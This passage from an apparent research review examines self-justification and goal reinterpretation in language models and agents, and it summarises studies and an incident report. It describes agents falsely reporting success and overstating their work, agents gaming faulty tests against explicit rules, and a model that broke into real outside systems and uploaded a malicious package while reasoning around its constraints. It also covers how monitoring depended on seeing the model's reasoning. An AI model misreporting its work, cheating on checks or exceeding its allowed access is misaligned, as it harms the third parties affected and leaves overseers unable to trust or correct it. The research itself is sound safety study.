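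Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then sent it advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that model's usual accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the versions, the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". In a separate experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size.

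| Share of first answers that Gemma changed | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Its own answer, opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Showing the model its own answer also increased its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each option rather than by its stated confidence.

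Chen and Risen's artifact cannot explain this result, because the two conditions differed only in whether Gemma was shown its first answers, and those answers were equally informative about its starting tendencies in both.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was merely copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes showed it the wrong number as its own first answer. It changed these wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when it saw its real answer. This shows that it did not simply copy whatever it saw, though a model may copy more on hard questions about latitude, where mistakes are less obvious.

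The researchers think that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. It may instead treat its earlier answer as a sign of the evidence behind it, as a person might reasonably trust a decision she made yesterday without repeating the reasoning. But then an answer from another model of similar size should also count as evidence, and it had no such effect. Imitation may explain the difference more simply. In human conversations, speakers usually stand by their own statements more than by other people's, so a program trained to continue conversations would learn to do the same.

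The importance of authorship here seems to contradict Cummins and colleagues, who found that ratings of Putin followed the essay no matter who had written it. An essay's arguments and tone can influence later text regardless of its author, whereas the letter "a" or "b" conveys almost nothing except that somebody gave that answer. The two findings also concern different models, so both may be right. Repeating the essay experiment while varying both authorship and choice would show whether choosing matters more when the model is the author.

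Gemma did not behave like someone defending a decision in every respect. It gave opposing advice too much weight, not too little. If a model is 80 per cent sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says A, its confidence in B should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as this kind of calculation would justify. In the example, a fall of that size would take its confidence to about 0.37, and Gemma would switch to A. When Gemma could see its first answer, it still overreacted to opposing advice after the researchers adjusted for the confidence it gained from seeing that answer. A person reducing dissonance would instead be expected to look for reasons to dismiss such advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may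 have made the model too deferential.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, another OpenAI model, also stuck to their answers more when those answers were visible to them. All of these tests use factual questions, so they show models standing by a claim but do not show them valuing something more because they chose it.

### Newer tests, and the missing one

Several more recent papers use the language of dissonance to describe other things. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, measured how readily four models accept evidence that conflicts with what they have said about 12 health claims, and found that the models hardly moved towards claims that were clearly false. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave five models contradictory prompts and looked for hedging or sudden changes of position. Neither paper tested whether a model changes its view to fit something it has done. *A Quantitative Approach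 to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models but is about conformity.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) comes closer. It used language models to play characters in simulated versions of the classic experiments, some of them built to reason according to Festinger's theory, Aronson's or Bem's. A basic character without any of these theories showed no attitude change in any condition. GPT-4o wasn't given a theory either, yet its ratings changed a lot after a single essay, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model or on how researchers set up the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025, and current models may behave differently from both.

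No published experiment appears to have tested a language model for sour grapes. Researchers could give a model a task with an invented measure of success, tell it at random that it had succeeded or failed, and ask how much the result was worth. They could also ask what counts as success before and after this report, to see whether the model reinterprets the goal. Ratings alone would not be enough, because a model would also rate a goal lower after a report of failure if it were merely continuing the tone of the conversation. To control for this, some runs would have to attribute the same failure to another model, and all runs could end with a choice between retrying the original goal and taking an easier one.

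## Learned agents rewarded for appearing to succeed

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by giving it tasks and scoring its attempts. Training software then adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. Developers use this method to train agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file reader or a web browser, and then report what they did.

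An evaluator, whether a person or a program, can rarely check everything, so it rewards apparent success, meaning whatever it accepts as success, whether or not the agent reached the goal. False success occurs when an agent reports that a task is complete but the state of the world shows that it is not.

### How reward can favour an easy reading

Suppose an agent truly completes 40 per cent of its tasks. The evaluator pays 1 for each task it accepts as complete and nothing for the rest. It accepts every true claim of success and 70 per cent of the false ones. If the agent admits its failures, it earns on average

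0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40

per task. If it does exactly the same work but always claims success, it earns

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82.

If the evaluator also deducts c whenever it catches a false claim, always claiming success earns 0.82 − 0.18c. This is less than 0.40 only if c is above 0.42 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.33, which is more than twice the reward for a success. This threshold depends only on the odds that a false claim is accepted, here 0.7 to 0.3, and not on the agent's success rate, because true successes earn the same under both policies. If the evaluator accepted 90 per cent of false claims, the penalty would have to exceed 9.

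The evaluator could also reward honesty. If admitting a failure earned 0.4 and a caught false claim brought a penalty of 1, the agent would average 0.4 on a failed task whether it admitted the failure or claimed success.

Reward can have this effect even if the agent never contradicts its own standard. A request to "review these files" could mean opening every file, or only enough of them to find the main problems. An agent that opens half the files has failed if it works from the strict reading, and it gets no reward for an honest report. If it works from the easier reading, it has finished by its own standard, so it reports a completed review and is usually rewarded.

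Suppose 10 per cent of attempts start from the easy reading. Each round of training multiplies each reading's share of attempts by its reward, 0.82 for the easy reading and 0.40 for the other, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent. The easy reading then accounts for about 49 per cent of attempts after three rounds, 80 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. Real training is more complicated, but it also favours the easy reading whenever the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. The agent does not need to feel discomfort, have a self-image or compare the readings for this to happen. The process resembles surrogation in companies, except that the training software substitutes one reading for the other.

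### Three possible causes

Reward is only one possible cause of a flattering report. A model may also be imitating people, who often describe their own work generously, or it may have misjudged how much of the task it had completed.

| Cause | What the errors should look like | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Familiar human excuses, present before any training by reward | Different examples in the text the model is continuing |
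| Selection by reward | Mostly in the agent's favour, and more common as training goes on | Stricter evaluators, or reward for admitting failure |
| Honest error | In both directions, including finished tasks that the agent calls unfinished | Better information about the state of the task |

These causes can work together. An agent may learn an excuse from human text, and reward may then make that excuse more common. Reward can also make honest errors one-sided. Suppose an agent mistakes some failures for successes and equally many successes for failures. With the evaluator above, a failure mistaken for a success earns 0.7 on average, while a success mistaken for a failure earns nothing. Training would tend to preserve the first mistake and remove the second, even though both were sincere.

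### How often agents report false success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents built on models from eight families. A program checked whether each agent had produced the right result, such as a refund or a changed booking. Agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures they claimed success in their closing message.

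| Type of customer service | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The often-quoted range of 45 to 48 per cent therefore measures how often agents give a false report when they fail, not how often customers receive one overall. The rate ranged from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

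Advani also examined older coding agents that worked with simulated email, shopping and payment apps and recorded "success" or "fail" when they finished. Among failed runs with a recorded status, the agents had recorded "success" in 75.8 per cent (1,425 of 1,879). This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded a failure, and it leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Counting those runs as failures lowers the share for the two designs to about 49 per cent.

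In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false success, but cautions that telecom was the only such domain. A customer who can report that the phone is still broken also gives the agent better information, so false success would also drop if it came from honest error.

Evaluators as lenient as the one in the illustration seem to exist. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The best judge rated a false success as more doubtful than a true one only 64 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Confident wording raised the judges' ratings whether or not the agent had succeeded. Advani then had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident announcements, leaving the rest of each record unchanged. Two of the judges each changed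 their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

Some models have also learned to exploit this weakness during training. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Another model learned to append statements that its answers were helpful or perfect. These cases are good evidence that reward can select for the appearance of success, though some evaluators are harder to sway. In one test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

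False claims are also common in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real software developers, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. They separately classified 339 claims that agents withdrew after a developer challenged them, and 69 per cent of these overstated success. In one case an agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every command because each began with a comment. The agent did change the code, and may not have noticed the fault.

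*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files small enough for every model to read in full, so lack of information is a weaker excuse here. Reading a single distinctive line of a file counted as opening it, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

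The text the agent was working from included a record of which files it had opened, so it did not have to guess. It could still have lost track, or taken "review" to mean something less than opening every file. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning can favour appearing to succeed over actually succeeding, but they tested finished models, so they cannot show what training contributed.

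### Misjudging the state of a task

The best evidence for honest error comes from agents that understate what they have done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. Each model saw only what was in front of it, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report.

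Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each achieved the right result in about 40 per cent of tasks. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1 per cent of all tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4 per cent, because it often kept going until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 were more likely to report things that had not happened. Reward for apparent success can explain false claims, but not why an agent would complete a task and fail to report it. Some of the missing reports may have had other causes, such as an agent forgetting the instruction to report.

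Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents label each message with the stage the task had reached: the agent needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. Five of the systems they tested were least accurate in the middle of a task. When these systems gave a wrong label at that point, they named an earlier stage 82 to 90 per cent of the time and claimed completion too soon 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

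In the middle of a task, two of the three possible wrong labels name an earlier stage, so random mistakes would understate progress about two thirds of the time. The actual mistakes understated it more often than that, which is the opposite of self-flattery. Some newer systems were accurate in the middle of tasks but labelled only 48 to 64 per cent of finished tasks as complete. An agent with a general tendency to claim success should be most accurate on finished tasks.

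Honest error does not account for everything. Wang and colleagues also found that agents' reports changed with the conditions for continuing a task, even when progress on the task did not. In one example, an agent had to restore a phone connection to at least 200 megabits per second, measured 27.5, and declared the job done. It may have misread the result, forgotten the threshold or treated a working connection as good enough. Only the last is goal reinterpretation, but the final report looks the same in all three cases.

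### Goals that drift

An agent can also move away from its goal gradually, before it reports anything, which researchers call goal drift. This counts as reinterpretation only if the agent treats its new behavior as a way of pursuing the original goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated investment fund and were told to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to favour environmentally friendly companies. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted towards the environmental goal. Newer models hardly drifted over 30 rounds.

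The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the profit goal. Some other models identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. The newer models had not made the earlier decisions, so they had nothing of their own to justify, and the simplest explanation is that they imitated the text in front of them. This tendency varies by setting, as most models recovered when Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room.

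Part of the drift came from vague instructions. Agents often wrote messages that fitted the profit goal while keeping environmental shares they had inherited. When the researchers stated that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting, but most other models improved little. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent may have been unsure what the goal required, or may have interpreted it in a way that suited its existing preferences.

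Training can produce that second kind of bias. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that after models were trained towards one behaviour, they interpreted contrary instructions as permitting it.

### A simulation that was the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. The exercises used fictional targets, and the instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

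In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In the reasoning it wrote between actions, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real only about 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the fresh copies had to say whether the evidence was real, whereas the original model ignored the question 27 per cent of the time. But in the remaining 72 per cent of cases, it attributed the evidence to the simulation.

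Anthropic also replayed the incident, pausing at different points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package. It rose again, to between 30 and 40 per cent, after software condensed the long record the model was working from. The accumulated text therefore seems to have affected its answers.

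Some of the follow-up conversations closely resemble dissonance reduction. In one, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the estimate to at most 1 or 2 per cent when the questioner asked why it was going ahead. Across similar conversations, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time. A person who answered this way might be relieving discomfort, but a model could give the same answers because they fit a long record of carrying out the plan.

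Another result supports that simpler account. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named targets were allowed, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

The incident also offers some support for honest error. Many of the tasks in the model's training were simulated, so it may have learned to assume a simulation when unsure, and that assumption had usually been right. But if honest error were the whole explanation, stronger evidence of a real target should have changed what the model did. At one point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its surroundings might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it continued with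 the plan about as often as before. The model abandoned its original route only when Anthropic added an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet.

Anthropic searched its training records for cases in which a model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it, to look for effects of reward. For Mythos 5, such cases fell from 3.4 per cent of attempts early in training to 2.0 per cent late in training. Strong selection by reward should have made this reasoning more common. In 42 per cent of the cases, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing. In another 13 per cent it found a loophole, and in 11 per cent it explained away a failure. Rationalizing after the fact, the kind of reasoning most like the chemistry student's, made up only 0.1 per cent.

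Other results show that reward can at least influence the behaviour. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible, and a model earns a reward on them only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, biased reasoning averaged 2.8 in that version, 4.1 in the released version and 5.2 in the version from which both had developed. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a simulation of a different attack, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models did.

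Anthropic found no single root cause. It was also assessing its own models and used other language models to grade much of the evidence, so its figures are less certain than they look. The persuasive reasoning affected monitoring too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent without it.

### Cheating that spreads once accepted

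Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct solution always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that it could not complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of runs when it worked alone.

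Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. The label itself had an effect, because when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the same cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

In one condition, agents had no teammates' work to copy, but they read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Knowing what the evaluator would accept was apparently enough to lead many agents to break an explicit rule.

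Vaid offers two explanations for the spread: agents may treat the acceptance of past cheats as permission, or they may learn a method from the record. The effects of the label and of the sentence about acceptance support the first explanation. Some of the agents' written reasoning does too, such as "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", though models do not always write down what influenced them. But after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one still cheated. Rejection gives no permission, so seeing the method must have had some effect.

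Uncertainty about the task probably contributed too. Some agents may have taken the faulty test as a sign of what the project required. A note saying the test was known to be faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. All these models had learned from human text, so imitation of people cannot fully explain the cheating. Differences in later training may explain Claude's result, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and did not compare training methods. The tasks were also all of one type, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

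### Which parts of the human case carry over

The closest human parallel is the employee in the model by Eyster and colleagues, who gains by persuading her boss to adopt a flattering standard. An agent rewarded according to an evaluator's verdict is in much the same position. It does not need to foresee the benefit, because training can favour reports that win a good verdict even if the agent does not plan them.

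Vagueness also matters in both cases. Hsee's manager could choose Paris only while the sales forecast was uncertain, and Mythos 5 kept to its route only while it could explain the evidence as part of a simulation. Setting a precise standard before the work starts limits how far people can shift their criteria, so it should help with agents too, provided that the evaluator can check whether they met it.

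There is much less reason to attribute discomfort or the protection of a self-image to these agents. The dissonance tests on language models did not establish either, and imitation, reward and error can account for the agents' behaviour without them. Vaid found that 72 of 84 agents repeated an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. An agent that needed to justify its past conduct should have been more likely to repeat its own cheat. None of these studies measured sour grapes, because the researchers recorded what agents did and reported, not how much they valued a goal they had missed.

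Timing is a less useful sign of motivated change in agents than in people. The chemistry student reinterprets her goal after she sees her mark, but an agent that was rewarded in the past for an easy reading of its goal may already have that reading when it starts a new task. Researchers could check by asking the agent at the start what would count as success and comparing its answer with its final report. If its standard was loose from the start, that would suggest selection by reward or a misunderstanding of the task. If the standard loosened only in failing runs, the change would look more like the student's.

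People who change their standards usually keep the new ones, but Vaid's agents kept theirs only within a single conversation. When the same conversation moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Using a model does not change the numbers inside it, so a lower standard adopted during one task is lost when the text of that task is gone, unless developers later use the text to train another model.
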